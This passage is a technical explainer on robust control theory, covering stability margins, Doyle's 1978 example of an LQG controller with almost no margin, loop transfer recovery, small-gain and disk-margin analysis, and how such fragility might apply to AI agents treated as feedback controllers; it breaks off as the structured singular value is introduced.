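# Hidden fragility in feedback: what robust control found in optimal controllers, and whether AI agents share it

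## Feedback loops, models and stability margins

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as intended by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Robust control is the part that deals with errors in the designer's knowledge of the system. It took shape in the late 1970s, after engineers found that mathematically optimal controllers could fail when the real system differed slightly from the equations used to design them.

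Engineers call the system they want to control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a market or a person. The controller, which machine learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that turns observations of the plant into actions on it. In a feedback loop, the controller's action changes the plant, a sensor measures the change, and the next action depends on that measurement. A thermostat works this way. A toaster on a timer runs without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. Open-loop control suits plants that behave repeatably and manoeuvres too fast for any sensor to help (*Physical AI*, 2026), but it cannot correct an error that appears after the action has begun.

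Feedback also lets sensor noise into the plant and can introduce instability. A loop is stable if the error dies out after a disturbance, and unstable if the error grows until something breaks or reaches a limit. Even when every correction opposes the error, a loop can be unstable because the corrections are too strong or too late.

### A loop with one number in it

Suppose the plant has one measured output, say the temperature of a room, and let the error e be the target minus the output. At each step the controller applies a correction of k times the error. The plant responds by moving its output by m times the correction. The next error is therefore

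e(t+1) = e(t) − m·k·e(t) = (1 − km)·e(t).

The number m is the plant's gain, or how strongly the plant responds to a push. The designer does not know m exactly and works from a description called the nominal model, in which m = 1. The difference between the nominal model and the real plant is the model uncertainty. The product km is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal.

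After n steps the error is (1 − km)ⁿ times its initial value. It shrinks to zero when 1 − km is between −1 and 1, or equivalently when km is between 0 and 2.

With k = 1, the nominal loop performs as well as possible, since one correction removes the whole error. The plant's true gain can also rise to just under twice its nominal value without making the loop unstable. With k = 1.9, each correction overshoots, so on the nominal model the error changes sign and shrinks by 10% at every step. This loop goes unstable once m passes 2/1.9, a rise of about 5%. At m = 1.06, the error grows by 1.4% a step and doubles in about fifty steps.

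With k = 0.1, the error on the nominal model also shrinks by 10% a step, but without changing sign. A test that recorded only the size of the error, on a plant with m exactly 1, could not distinguish k = 0.1 from k = 1.9. Yet the k = 0.1 loop remains stable under almost a twentyfold increase in the plant's gain. The k = 1.9 loop has hidden fragility, meaning that it performs well on its nominal model but fails under a small change that ordinary testing does not include.

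Delay also reduces the stability margin. If the controller acts on the error from one step ago, the next error is e(t) − km·e(t−1), and the upper limit on km falls from 2 to 1. The k = 1 controller, which was well within the limit without delay, is now exactly at it. An error that starts at 1 cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 forever.

| Correction k | Next error as a multiple of the present one, when m = 1 | Plant gain m at which the loop stops being stable | Whole steps of delay the loop stands, when m = 1 |
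|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | none |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | about 1.05 | none |

Two changes that are harmless separately can also make the loop unstable together. With k = 0.9, the loop stays stable after either a 20% rise in the plant's gain or a delay of one step. With both, the error grows, because the higher gain raises km to 1.08 and the delay lowers the limit on km to 1, so testing one change at a time will miss the problem.

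If the plant is unstable without control, km also has a lower limit. For example, if the error would grow by half at each step without correction, the factor becomes 1.5 − km, and km has to stay between 0.5 and 2.5. The loop then fails if the plant responds too weakly as well as too strongly.

### Gain margin, phase margin and delay margin

Most plants have many variables and respond differently to slow and fast signals. Engineers therefore describe a loop by what it does to sine waves. They cut the loop open at one point, feed in a steady sine wave, and observe what comes back. In a linear loop (one whose response to the sum of two signals is the sum of its responses to each), the returning signal is a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and shifted in time. The shift, measured as a fraction of a cycle and usually given in degrees, is called the phase.

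The controller subtracts what comes back. If the wave returns half a cycle late, subtracting it amounts to adding it. If it also returns at its original size, the loop can sustain that oscillation with no outside push. Writing L for the loop's response at a given frequency, this borderline case is L = −1, and stability margins measure how far a stable loop is from it:

- The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response can be multiplied before the loop goes unstable. In the simplest case its upper end is 1/|L|, taken at the frequency where the wave returns half a cycle late.
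- The phase margin is the extra phase shift the loop tolerates. It is the gap between the actual shift and half a cycle, at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size.
- The delay margin is the extra delay the loop tolerates. In the simplest case it equals the phase margin, in radians, divided by the frequency at which engineers read the phase margin, in radians per second.

Designers commonly want a feedback loop to have a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees and to remain stable at two to five times its nominal gain.

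Because the delay margin is the phase margin divided by frequency, an engineer who checks only the phase margin can miss a large drop in the delay margin. In a worked example from the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, a loop has a phase margin of about 100 degrees at 0.5 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of about 3.5 seconds. Multiplying the controller's gain by ten makes the loop react faster. The phase margin falls only to about 85 degrees, but the frequency at which it is measured rises to 5 radians per second, so the delay margin drops to 0.3 seconds.

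MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture from a control course, relates these margins to model uncertainty. It writes the true plant as (1 + δ) times the nominal model, where δ is a relative error that may vary with frequency. The lecture's example is a magnetic levitation rig whose equations have an acceptable form but include several constants with doubtful values. A gain margin covers errors that only rescale the plant's response, and a phase margin covers those that only shift its phase. The proof uses a gradual change from the nominal model to the true plant. During this change, the loop can lose stability only by passing through a self-sustaining oscillation, so if no permitted δ produces one at any frequency, the true loop is also stable.

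A stability margin guarantees stability against only one kind of error, and the k = 0.9 loop shows that this guarantee can fail when two kinds occur together. H-infinity control and the structured singular value, both developed in the following decade, handle much wider classes of error.

### Optimal control: LQR, the Kalman filter and LQG

Around 1960, control theorists learned to compute controllers that designers had previously tuned by hand. Athans (1984), in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, recalls the excitement of 1958 to 1966, when Rudolf Kalman and others recast the subject in terms of the plant's state. The state is a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and temperatures, that is enough to predict what the plant will do next under a given input.

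The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, assumes a linear model and a measurement of the whole state. The designer chooses a cost that adds up the squared deviations from target and the squared control effort, each with a weight. The controller with the lowest total cost makes each action a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. In the one-number loop, with a cost of e² plus r times the squared correction at each step, the optimal k is exactly 1 when control effort has no penalty (r = 0) and less than 1 when it does. LQR therefore never gives k = 1.9 for that plant. The loop it does give stays stable even if the plant's gain nearly doubles, so a controller is not fragile merely because it is optimal.

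Sensors seldom measure the whole state, and their measurements are noisy. The Kalman filter estimates the state from these measurements. It runs a copy of the nominal model alongside the plant, predicts the next measurement, and compares the prediction with the actual reading. It then adjusts its state estimate to remove part of the difference. How much it removes depends on how noisy the designer assumes the sensors and the plant are. When the model is right and the noise has the assumed statistics, no other estimate has a smaller average squared error.

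The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller combines the two by applying LQR to the Kalman filter's estimate as though the estimate were the true state. "Gaussian" refers to the bell-shaped distribution of the noise. A theorem called the separation principle shows that one can design the regulator as if there were no noise, design the filter without regard to the regulator, and still get the controller with the lowest expected cost. According to Athans, two pairs of researchers arrived at LQG independently in 1961, and it took another decade to prove all the results rigorously.

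An LQG design uses the nominal model twice, once to compute the regulator's weights and again inside the filter, which runs the model as long as the controller operates. The cost function accounts for random disturbances and sensor noise but has no term for the possibility that the model is wrong.

### The submarine and the aircraft

By the mid-1970s, attempts to use LQG on realistic vehicles had begun to disappoint. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), a retrospective editorial, gives two examples.

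The first is a classified design study for the Trident submarine. In their account, an LQG controller caused the vessel to surface unexpectedly in nonlinear simulations with moderately rough seas. Michael Athans of MIT, a consultant on the study, had described it differently thirteen years earlier. He dates the work to 1973, calls the design "LQ-based", and does not mention surfacing. He wrote that large disturbances drove one control surface to the end of its travel, and the submarine oscillated while the surface stayed there. A control surface at its limit cannot respond further to larger commands, so the plant's effective gain falls. Athans concluded that nobody knew how much change in gain an LQ or LQG design with several inputs could tolerate, and MIT began research on the question. The details remain uncertain because the original report is classified. In both accounts, rough conditions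 exposed a weakness that the optimal design had not addressed.

The second example, a study of NASA's F-8C Crusader aircraft, is less clear-cut. In *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, a conference paper of December 1975, Athans, Greene and colleagues used linear models of sixteen flight conditions to design a separate LQG controller for each. They blended the controllers' commands according to which model best matched the sensor readings, because a controller used outside its own flight condition could make the loop unstable or, more often, perform poorly. Their wind-tunnel data for the aircraft also disagreed with their data from a simulation. Even so, the blended system did well in simulation, and the aircraft's responses hardly changed when the team left the true flight condition out of the set of models. But the journal version of 1977, as Safonov and Fan quote it, reported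 "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the design.

Neither episode isolates model error as the cause of a failure, as a controlled experiment would, but both matter because of the work they prompted. Stability margins had been central to the older theory of single loops, but the optimal designs of the 1960s did not use them. In 1971 Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran complained that LQG ignored the essential requirement that a loop keep an adequate margin when several gains change at once. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a student of Athans, proved that LQR acting continuously on the full state stays stable even if the gains in all input channels change at once, each rising by any amount or falling by up to half. Wong's result did not cover loops in which a Kalman filter estimates the state, and in 1978 John Doyle gave an example of such a loop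 in which the margin almost vanishes.

### An AI agent as the controller

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal and receives the results of each one before it takes the next. That makes it a controller in a feedback loop. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models this loop with equations. In this model, the plant is a physical system. The agent's action depends on its observations, memory, tool outputs and messages from people, and much of this information is out of date when the agent acts on it. The paper includes a term for the ambiguity of human language but sets it to zero, leaving it for later work.

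*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) also treats an agent as a closed loop that advances in discrete steps, but it defines the controller differently. It treats the language model alone as open-loop, and the controller as the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, checks the results and keeps its memory. The division matters little to someone affected by the agent's actions, since the model and harness jointly determine what the agent does and so together make up the controller.

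The plant is then whatever the agent acts on, such as a code base, a customer, or a hospital with its staff and procedures. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) also treats people as part of a plant. It describes a "socio-technical plant" whose state includes human and organisational behaviour, although there the AI system is part of the plant and the people who oversee it are the controllers. The agent's nominal model is usually the picture of users and institutions it acquired from its training data, its simulators and the ratings it received, rather than a set of equations. The model uncertainty is the difference between that picture and the people the agent meets.

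An agent could keep a shop stocked by ordering the day's expected sales each morning, plus k times any shortfall from the target or minus k times any surplus. If the staff pass the orders on unchanged, m = 1. If they exaggerate every increase and decrease in the orders, m might be 2, and with k = 1 the shelves will swing between full and empty even though the agent's software hasn't changed. If deliveries arrive a day late, the same agent will cause swings even with m = 1.

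The arithmetic is exact for the linear loop but only suggestive for the shop, where people notice the swings and change what they do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends asking whether a loop between algorithms and society converges to a desirable state, instead of classifying it as positive or negative. Few researchers have used control theory to ask this about language models. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of their use in control systems, found that robustness to the uncertainty the models introduce remains largely unanalysed, and it lists no guarantees for a language model that controls a plant directly.

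Can an AI agent do well in training and testing and still be one small change in its surroundings away from instability, like the k = 1.9 controller? How much of what robust control has proved about linear plants helps predict, measure or prevent this when the plant consists of software, people and institutions?

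## Doyle's 1978 example: an optimal controller with almost no margin

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed with a single example that LQR's guaranteed tolerance for model error does not carry over when a Kalman filter estimates the state. The whole abstract reads "There are none," and the note, written for the engineering company Honeywell, is about one journal page long.

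### What LQR guarantees, and why

For a plant with one input, an LQR loop tolerates any gain factor above one half, as in Wong's result, and any phase shift of less than 60 degrees. MIT's lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the usual conditions, which are that the weights on the state and on control effort are all positive and that the cost has no term multiplying the two together.

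The guarantee rests on an inequality that Kalman published in 1964. Cut the loop at the plant's input and let L be its response to a sine wave, as before. L is a complex number, whose length gives the size of the returning wave and whose angle gives its phase. The equations for the optimal regulator imply that, at every frequency,

|1 + L|² = 1 + (a sum of squares).

The sum of squares is the penalty on the state's response to the sine wave, relative to the penalty on the control effort. It cannot be negative, so |1 + L| is at least 1. This means that L is always at least a distance of 1 from the critical point −1.

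Both parts of the guarantee follow from that picture. Multiplying the plant's gain by m moves the critical point from −1 to −1/m. For every m above one half, the new point lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle that L never enters. The phase margin is measured at frequencies where the wave returns at its original size. At those frequencies, L is 1 away from zero and at least 1 away from −1. In the worst case, L, zero and −1 form an equilateral triangle, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

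Aircraft designers still use this result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), which deals with an unwanted rolling oscillation, lists as an advantage of LQR that the inequality guarantees the margins at every flight condition a production design has to cover. It also adds an estimator of outside disturbances to the loop. With the estimator included, the guarantee still holds at the aircraft's inputs, but the loop through the yaw-rate measurement has an upper gain limit of about 40 times the nominal gain.

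The guarantee is limited even when the controller measures the whole state. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, show that with several inputs it holds only if the cost function penalizes each input separately. For any gain error in one input channel, however small, they construct a two-input LQR loop that the error makes unstable. Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, give examples of LQR loops with very small margins against changes in the gain or phase of the open-loop plant. The guaranteed margins apply to a multiplier at the plant's input, but a real plant can vary elsewhere.

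The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts continuously. In the previous section's one-number loop, the controller acts in steps, and the optimal controller, k = 1, fails once the plant's gain doubles. If the error in that loop grew tenfold at each step without correction, and the objective did not penalize control effort, the optimal k would be 10. The loop would then remain stable only if the gain error were less than 10% in either direction.

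### Doyle's plant

Doyle's plant has one input and one measured output. In an equivalent form, the output y obeys

y″ = 2y′ − y + m·u,

where y′ is the velocity, y″ the acceleration, u the control action and m the plant's gain, nominally 1. The term −y acts like a spring pulling the output back to its target at zero. The term 2y′ is friction with the wrong sign: it pushes in the direction of motion, so any movement grows. Engineers write this plant as m/(s − 1)², where s is the rate at which a signal grows or decays. Take the unit of time to be a second.

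Random jolts of intensity σ disturb the position and, twice as strongly, the velocity in the same direction. The sensor measures only position, with noise of intensity 1. The cost function is the squared control action plus q times the squared velocity, with no term for position.

If the controller could measure velocity, the optimal action would be u = −f·y′, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). This is ordinary friction, added to overcome the false kind. Substituting it into the plant gives

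y″ = −(mf − 2)·y′ − y,

which is stable whenever m is above 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, the gain can at least halve, as the guarantee requires. It can also rise without limit.

The LQG controller has to estimate the velocity. Write ŷ and v̂ for the filter's estimates of position and velocity, and e for the measured position minus ŷ. The filter and regulator together are

ŷ′ = v̂ + d·e

v̂′ = 2v̂ − ŷ + u + 2d·e

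u = −f·v̂

with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Apart from the terms in e, the first two lines are a copy of the nominal model. The control action enters that copy with a gain of 1, whatever the true value of m.

### The margin, worked out

A linear loop's deviations grow or decay as e raised to the power st, for particular values of s. In this loop they are the solutions of the following equation, in which p stands for s − 1:

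p²(p² + (d + f)p + df + d + f) + m·df(2p + 1) = 0.

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. When m is 1, the left side factors into (p² + fp + f)(p² + dp + d). The first factor describes the LQR loop and the second the filter's error, and both are stable. This factorization is the separation principle in algebraic form. For any other m, the left side does not factor this way, so the stability of the LQR loop and the filter does not guarantee that the full loop is stable.

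Now take q = σ = 60, which makes f and d both equal to 10. Written in powers of s, the equation becomes

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m) = 0.

The loop is stable only if every coefficient is positive, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. Doyle's note uses only these two conditions because they are enough to prove that the margin can vanish, but they do not guarantee stability. The full Routh test, a standard check on the coefficients of such an equation, also requires 16·66·c to exceed c² + 16²·h, where c is the coefficient of s and h is the constant term. This raises the lower limit to about 0.930 and leaves the upper limit at 1.010.

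With the same plant and weights, an LQR controller keeps the loop stable for any gain m above 0.2. Replacing the measured velocity with an optimal estimate reduces the allowable increase in gain from unlimited to 1%.

| q and σ | f and d | LQG loop is stable for m between | LQR loop is stable for m above |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 and 1.0625 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.930 and 1.010 | 0.2 |
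| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 and 1.0001 | 0.02 |

The upper limit is 1 + 1/(df), so no choice of q and σ lets the gain rise by more than 6.25%. Raising q and σ makes the LQG loop more fragile while the LQR loop becomes more tolerant. Doyle pointed out that designers often raised them, by penalizing control effort less or assuming larger disturbances, to informally make a loop less sensitive to errors.

The failure is also hard to spot in a short trial. With q = σ = 60 and m = 1.02, a deviation takes about 16 seconds to double. Below m = 0.930, the loop instead oscillates slowly, with a period of about 18 seconds near that limit, and each swing is larger than the last.

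### Why an error of one per cent is enough

Suppose the output stays at y = 1. In the nominal model, the spring should be pulling it back towards zero. With f = d = 10, the filter's estimates settle at a position of 0.990 and a velocity of −0.099, which is a slow movement towards zero. The measured output is not moving, so the filter's correction term cancels the estimated velocity, as if a run of random jolts were pushing the output away from zero at the same speed.

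The regulator then opposes the estimated velocity by pushing outwards with a force of 10 × 0.099, or 0.990, against a spring that pulls inwards with a force of 1. On the nominal plant, this leaves about 1% of the spring's force to bring the output back. If m is 1.02, the outward push becomes 1.01, which is stronger than the spring's pull, and the output drifts away.

The filter assumes that the effect of the control action is known exactly, so it attributes any gap between prediction and measurement to a random jolt. An error in m therefore produces a false velocity estimate, and the regulator acts on it. At zero frequency the loop response L is −0.990, within about 0.01 of the critical point. LQR would have kept it at least 1 away.

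The cost function penalises only movement, and in the nominal model a steady disturbance of the assumed kind does not change where the output comes to rest. The optimisation does not reward strong correction of a displaced output, because the small remaining force is enough when the model is perfect.

Lehtomaki and colleagues generalize this diagnosis by proving that an LQG loop keeps LQR's margins if the model inside the filter always changes to match the plant. In Doyle's example, the loop would stay stable for any m above 0.2 if the filter used the true m. Designers can't count on this, because they would already have corrected the model for any error they knew about.

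### How typical the example is

Doyle's plant is unstable without control, and one might blame the tiny margin on that. The 1978 note adds that it is easy to construct stable plants with the same defect, but gives none. One appears when the friction in Doyle's plant gets its proper sign:

y″ = −2y′ − y + m·u.

The cost and sensor noise stay the same, but each jolt now moves the position and velocity in opposite directions instead of the same one. With q = σ = 140, f and d are again 10, and the LQG loop again goes unstable once m passes 1.01. This plant would settle by itself with the controller switched off, but its optimal controller makes it unstable if the actuator is slightly more than 1% stronger than expected.

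Designs not meant as counterexamples have also had small margins. Lehtomaki and colleagues reproduce a published single-input LQG design with a phase margin of less than 10 degrees, and remark that such controllers can look quite reasonable when judged only by their response over time.

A recent case comes from LIGO, which detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between suspended mirrors. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed a family of LQG controllers for one of the loops that keep the mirrors aligned. They varied the weight given to holding the mirrors still versus keeping control noise out of the detector's signal. Every controller had a phase margin below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. At some frequencies the closed loop amplified signals about 70 times more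 than it amplified slow ones. Because the interferometer's gains drift during operation, MacMillan and McCuller rejected these designs and added a limit on peak amplification, a form of the H-infinity method. The results were calculated on a fitted model, and nobody ran the fragile controllers on the instrument, but the weights came from the observatory's real aims.

Doyle's "There are none" means only that no single margin is guaranteed for every LQG problem. Any particular stable LQG loop still has some margin. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error a given LQG loop can tolerate, and reports no conflict with Doyle because the answer depends on the problem. Lehtomaki and colleagues also note cases in which the LQG loop has better margins than the LQR loop it came from.

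Industrial practice is also somewhat reassuring. Many plants run on model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at every step and often uses an estimate of the state, yet its users seldom discuss vanishing margins. Sensible weights may make bad cases rare, or engineers may catch them in testing. The stability proofs do not show which, because many of them assume a perfectly measured state, whereas the controller in Doyle's example has to estimate it.

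Fragility also makes a controller harder to design when the designer must learn the plant from data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) study a version of Doyle's example that runs in discrete time steps and has an unknown input gain, the counterpart of m. They prove a lower bound on how far any learned linear controller will fall short of the optimum in the worst case among plants near the true one, given enough recorded runs. A single quantity sets both the penalty on control effort and the sensor noise, and as it shrinks, the bound grows as its inverse 3/2 power. If that quantity is 100 times smaller, the same bound requires about 1,000 times as many runs. Giving the learning algorithm a longer history of measurements does not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. A later section covers related trouble with reinforcement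 learning on Doyle's own example.

### Loop transfer recovery

Much of the lost margin in Doyle's example comes from where the disturbance enters. If the random jolts acted only at the plant's input, they would add to the intended push u, just as an error in m adds (m − 1)·u. A filter designed for large jolts at the input would correct its velocity estimate strongly when the plant's gain is wrong, which would remove most of the false velocity.

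The table compares several controllers on the plant m/(s − 1)², using q = 1 for those that need a weight. The last column gives the extra delay each loop tolerates when m = 1.

| Controller | Stable for m between | Delay tolerated, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LQR, full state measured | 0.47 and infinity | 0.27 |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 and 1.06 | 0.13 |
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 and 1.0000002 | 0.25 |
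| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 and 1.08 | 0.13 |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 and 6.05 | 0.25 |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 and 167 | 0.27 |
| PID | 0.33 and infinity | 0.08 |

Moving the disturbance to the input changes little at σ = 1. At σ = 10¹², it raises the upper limit from practically 1 to 167. Assuming more noise therefore helps only if the noise enters in the right place.

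Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this into a design procedure called loop transfer recovery. When computing the filter, the designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input and gradually raises its intensity. The loop response L then approaches that of the LQR controller, and the margins recover. Doyle's 1978 note had already suggested the central idea of giving up some of the filter's optimality for robustness.

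With Doyle's disturbance and σ = 1, the filter multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted measurement by 4.2 to correct its position estimate and by 8.5 to correct its velocity estimate. Designing the filter for input noise of intensity 10⁶ raises those factors to about 47 and 1,090, so far more sensor noise reaches the actuator. The filter is also no longer the best estimator for the disturbances that actually occur.

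Lehtomaki and colleagues state that recovery works only for minimum-phase plants, which exclude, for example, a plant that first moves the wrong way when pushed. The margins return at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both. Even fully recovered margins are inadequate if the controller's gains are so high that the loop reacts at frequencies where the plant's phase is unknown. On Doyle's plant, LQR with q = 1,000,000 keeps its infinite gain margin and a phase margin of nearly 90 degrees, yet an extra delay of 1.6 milliseconds makes the loop unstable.

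As a check on the whole approach, the last row of the table shows a PID controller, a type widely used in industry. Its action is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Tuned by a simple published rule, with no noise model or cost function, it tolerates any m above 0.33 on Doyle's plant, so the plant is not hard to control robustly in this respect. The PID controller is not more robust in general, though, because it reacts quickly and tolerates less delay than any of the others.

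According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), control engineers generally trace modern robust control to the effort to restore the lost margins. Loop transfer recovery repairs an existing optimal design, whereas the methods that followed included model error in the design problem from the start.

### Recht's reading of the result

In *At least it's an ethos?*, Ben Recht (2026), who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning at Berkeley, contrasts the tinkering of AI research with control theory's insistence on proof. He argues that both traditions rely on optimal control. Researchers in one tradition hope that a good enough cost function, with correct updating of beliefs, will serve as a universal recipe for decisions, while those in the other use optimisation as a convenient way to tune many controller settings at once.

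Doyle's example matters to Recht because it undermines the reassurance that LQR offers. Full-state feedback has generous margins, but they collapse when the controller relies on a rational estimate of the state from uncertain measurements. Recht calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion". Beyond LQR, problems with long horizons and noisy measurements are usually too hard to solve exactly, so a large optimiser is not finding the optimum. Recht concludes that if the goal is only to minimise cost, "we get cheap, fragile garbage out", and that real robustness comes from engineering judgement and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

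Doyle's algebra strongly supports Recht's warning about cost functions. The LQG controller is optimal for the problem its designer specified, but it is fragile because that specification didn't account for errors in m. However, Recht overstates the case by describing every optimal control problem of reasonable complexity other than LQR as inherently fragile to model mismatch. On the same unstable plant, an LQG controller with a different noise model tolerates a sixfold rise in gain. Recht also acknowledges that a designer can build robustness into the optimisation, though this takes more computation and effort.

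Trust in pilot programmes also needs qualifying, because a trial can miss a small stability margin. With q = σ = 60, Doyle's controller would remain stable throughout a trial on any plant whose gain was within half a per cent of nominal, however long the trial lasted. The engineer has to find the stability limit by varying the gain deliberately or by calculation. Doyle's advice in 1978 was more modest than Recht's and easier to follow. He said that designers who use LQG must check the margins of each design, as their predecessors did with older methods.

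## Calculating how much model error a loop can stand

Doyle's advice to check the margins of each design is easy to follow when only one gain is uncertain. In most plants several things are uncertain at once, and varying them all in simulation takes too many trials. Control theorists developed calculations that cover a set of possible errors in one step. The simplest needs only a bound on the size of the error. The others give more precise answers, but the engineer has to know more about where the error enters or what form it takes.

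### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, developed stability conditions that do not assume a linear plant. The best known is the small-gain theorem. To use it, an engineer redraws the loop as two blocks connected in a ring, a step called "pulling out the uncertainty". One block, usually written Δ, contains everything unknown, and the other, M, contains the rest, including the nominal plant and the controller.

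The gain of a block is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal, where size usually means the square root of the signal's energy. For a stable linear block, this is the H-infinity norm, the peak of its frequency response. By the theorem, the loop is stable if both blocks are stable and the product of their gains is below 1. If the product is g, a disturbance of size 1 comes back no larger than g after one trip around the loop, g² after two, and so on. The total cannot exceed 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g).

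In the one-number loop, write the plant's gain as m = 1 + δ. The next error is then

e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t) − δ·k·e(t).

The unknown block takes in the correction k·e and returns δ times as much. The known block is the rest of the loop. Its gain is 1 when k is 1 or less, and k/(2 − k) when k is larger. For k = 1.9 the gain is 19, so the loop tolerates any δ smaller than 1/19, or about 5%, which is the same limit we found earlier.

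For k = 0.1 the known block's gain is 1, and the theorem guarantees stability only for δ between −1 and 1. The plant's gain can therefore safely double, but direct calculation shows that it can rise almost twentyfold. The guaranteed range is narrower because the theorem uses only the size of δ. An error of −1 makes m zero, which disconnects the controller from the plant, so the theorem can't guarantee stability at +1 either.

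When the errors are linear, an engineer can recover some of this lost tolerance by applying the test at each frequency separately. If a signal changes sign at every step, the known block with k = 0.1 shrinks it by a factor of 19. An error of just under 19 is therefore harmless at that frequency, as long as the error is smaller for slow signals. This helps with real plants because their models are usually least accurate at high frequencies. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) plot the measured responses of many hard disk drives against the one simple model that designers use for them all. The model fits well for slow signals, but above a certain frequency the drives differ from it, and from one another, in both gain and phase. The largest difference from the model at each frequency gives the bound that the theorem requires.

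The unknown block can also be nonlinear or change over time. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, apply the theorem to a nonlinear plant whose designer assumed that the actuator responds instantly. The real actuator lags behind its command by a time proportional to a small number ε. They treat the lag as a separate block with a gain of ε·γ₂, and write γ₁ for the gain of the rest of the loop. The loop is stable if ε is below 1/(γ₁γ₂), so an engineer can find a safe actuator speed from two gains without solving the plant's equations.

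The test's caution is justified if the unknown block could be any stable linear system of the given size, because some block at the limit does destabilise the loop. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a similar result for nonlinear and time-varying errors, using a modified definition of gain. The test understates how much error the loop can tolerate when the engineer knows more than the error's size. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the condition as "far from necessary" when Δ consists of several separate errors.

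### The sensitivity peak and the disk margin

The sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), is the factor by which feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance at each frequency. Since |1 + L| is the distance from L to −1, the critical point for stability, the peak of |S| is the inverse of the smallest distance. For LQR with full state measurement, this peak never exceeds 1. In Doyle's example with a 1% margin, it is at least 101.

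Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, gives a peak of at most 2 as a typical design target. A loop that meets it stays stable if the plant's gain changes by any factor between 2/3 and 2, or if its phase shifts by up to 29 degrees.

Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low sensitivity peak. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet give an extreme example, a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1. Both margins would pass an ordinary review, yet at one frequency L comes within about 0.12 of −1, so the sensitivity peak is above 8 and a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable. Controllers tuned by hand from graphs rarely had enough adjustable settings to end up like this. Seiler and colleagues warn that a computer searching a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop less tolerant of simultaneous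 errors in gain and phase.

The disk margin measures tolerance of such combinations. It multiplies L by a complex number f, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In the symmetric version,

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

Here δ is any complex number with magnitude less than α, and the permitted values of f fill a disk around 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk. It equals 1 divided by the peak of |S − 1/2|, which again follows from the small-gain theorem, with δ as the unknown block.

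For the loop L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), Seiler and colleagues find that the gain alone can rise by a factor of 3.6, or the phase alone can shift by 29.1 degrees, before the loop becomes unstable. The disk margin, which covers gain and phase changing together, is 0.46. The calculation also shows that a 23% gain increase combined with a 23-degree phase lag destabilises the loop at this limit. An engineer can put that combination into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the loop would fail.

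### Errors in several channels: the structured singular value

Plants with several inputs and outputs have several loops, and engineers have often checked them one at a time, holding the others at their nominal values. This can miss instability caused by small errors in several loops at once, as in a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs and two outputs, which Doyle introduced and Seiler and colleagues reproduce. When either loop is checked alone, its gain can rise without limit or fall almost to zero without causing instability, and its phase margin is 90 degrees. But if one input's gain is 10% low and the other's is 10% high, the system is unstable.

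The algebra is short. If the two gains are 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, stability requires

1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101·ε₁·ε₂ > 0.

The last term is zero whenever either error is zero, so testing one channel at a time cannot detect it. With errors of −0.1 and +0.1, the left side is −0.01. The instability also develops slowly. If the model's unit of time is a second, a deviation takes more than two minutes to double.

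The structured singular value, written μ (mu), handles errors in many places at once. Doyle introduced the name and notation in 1982. The engineer specifies a structure for Δ, such as "one independent error in each channel". At each frequency, μ is the inverse of the size of the smallest Δ with that structure that can sustain an oscillation:

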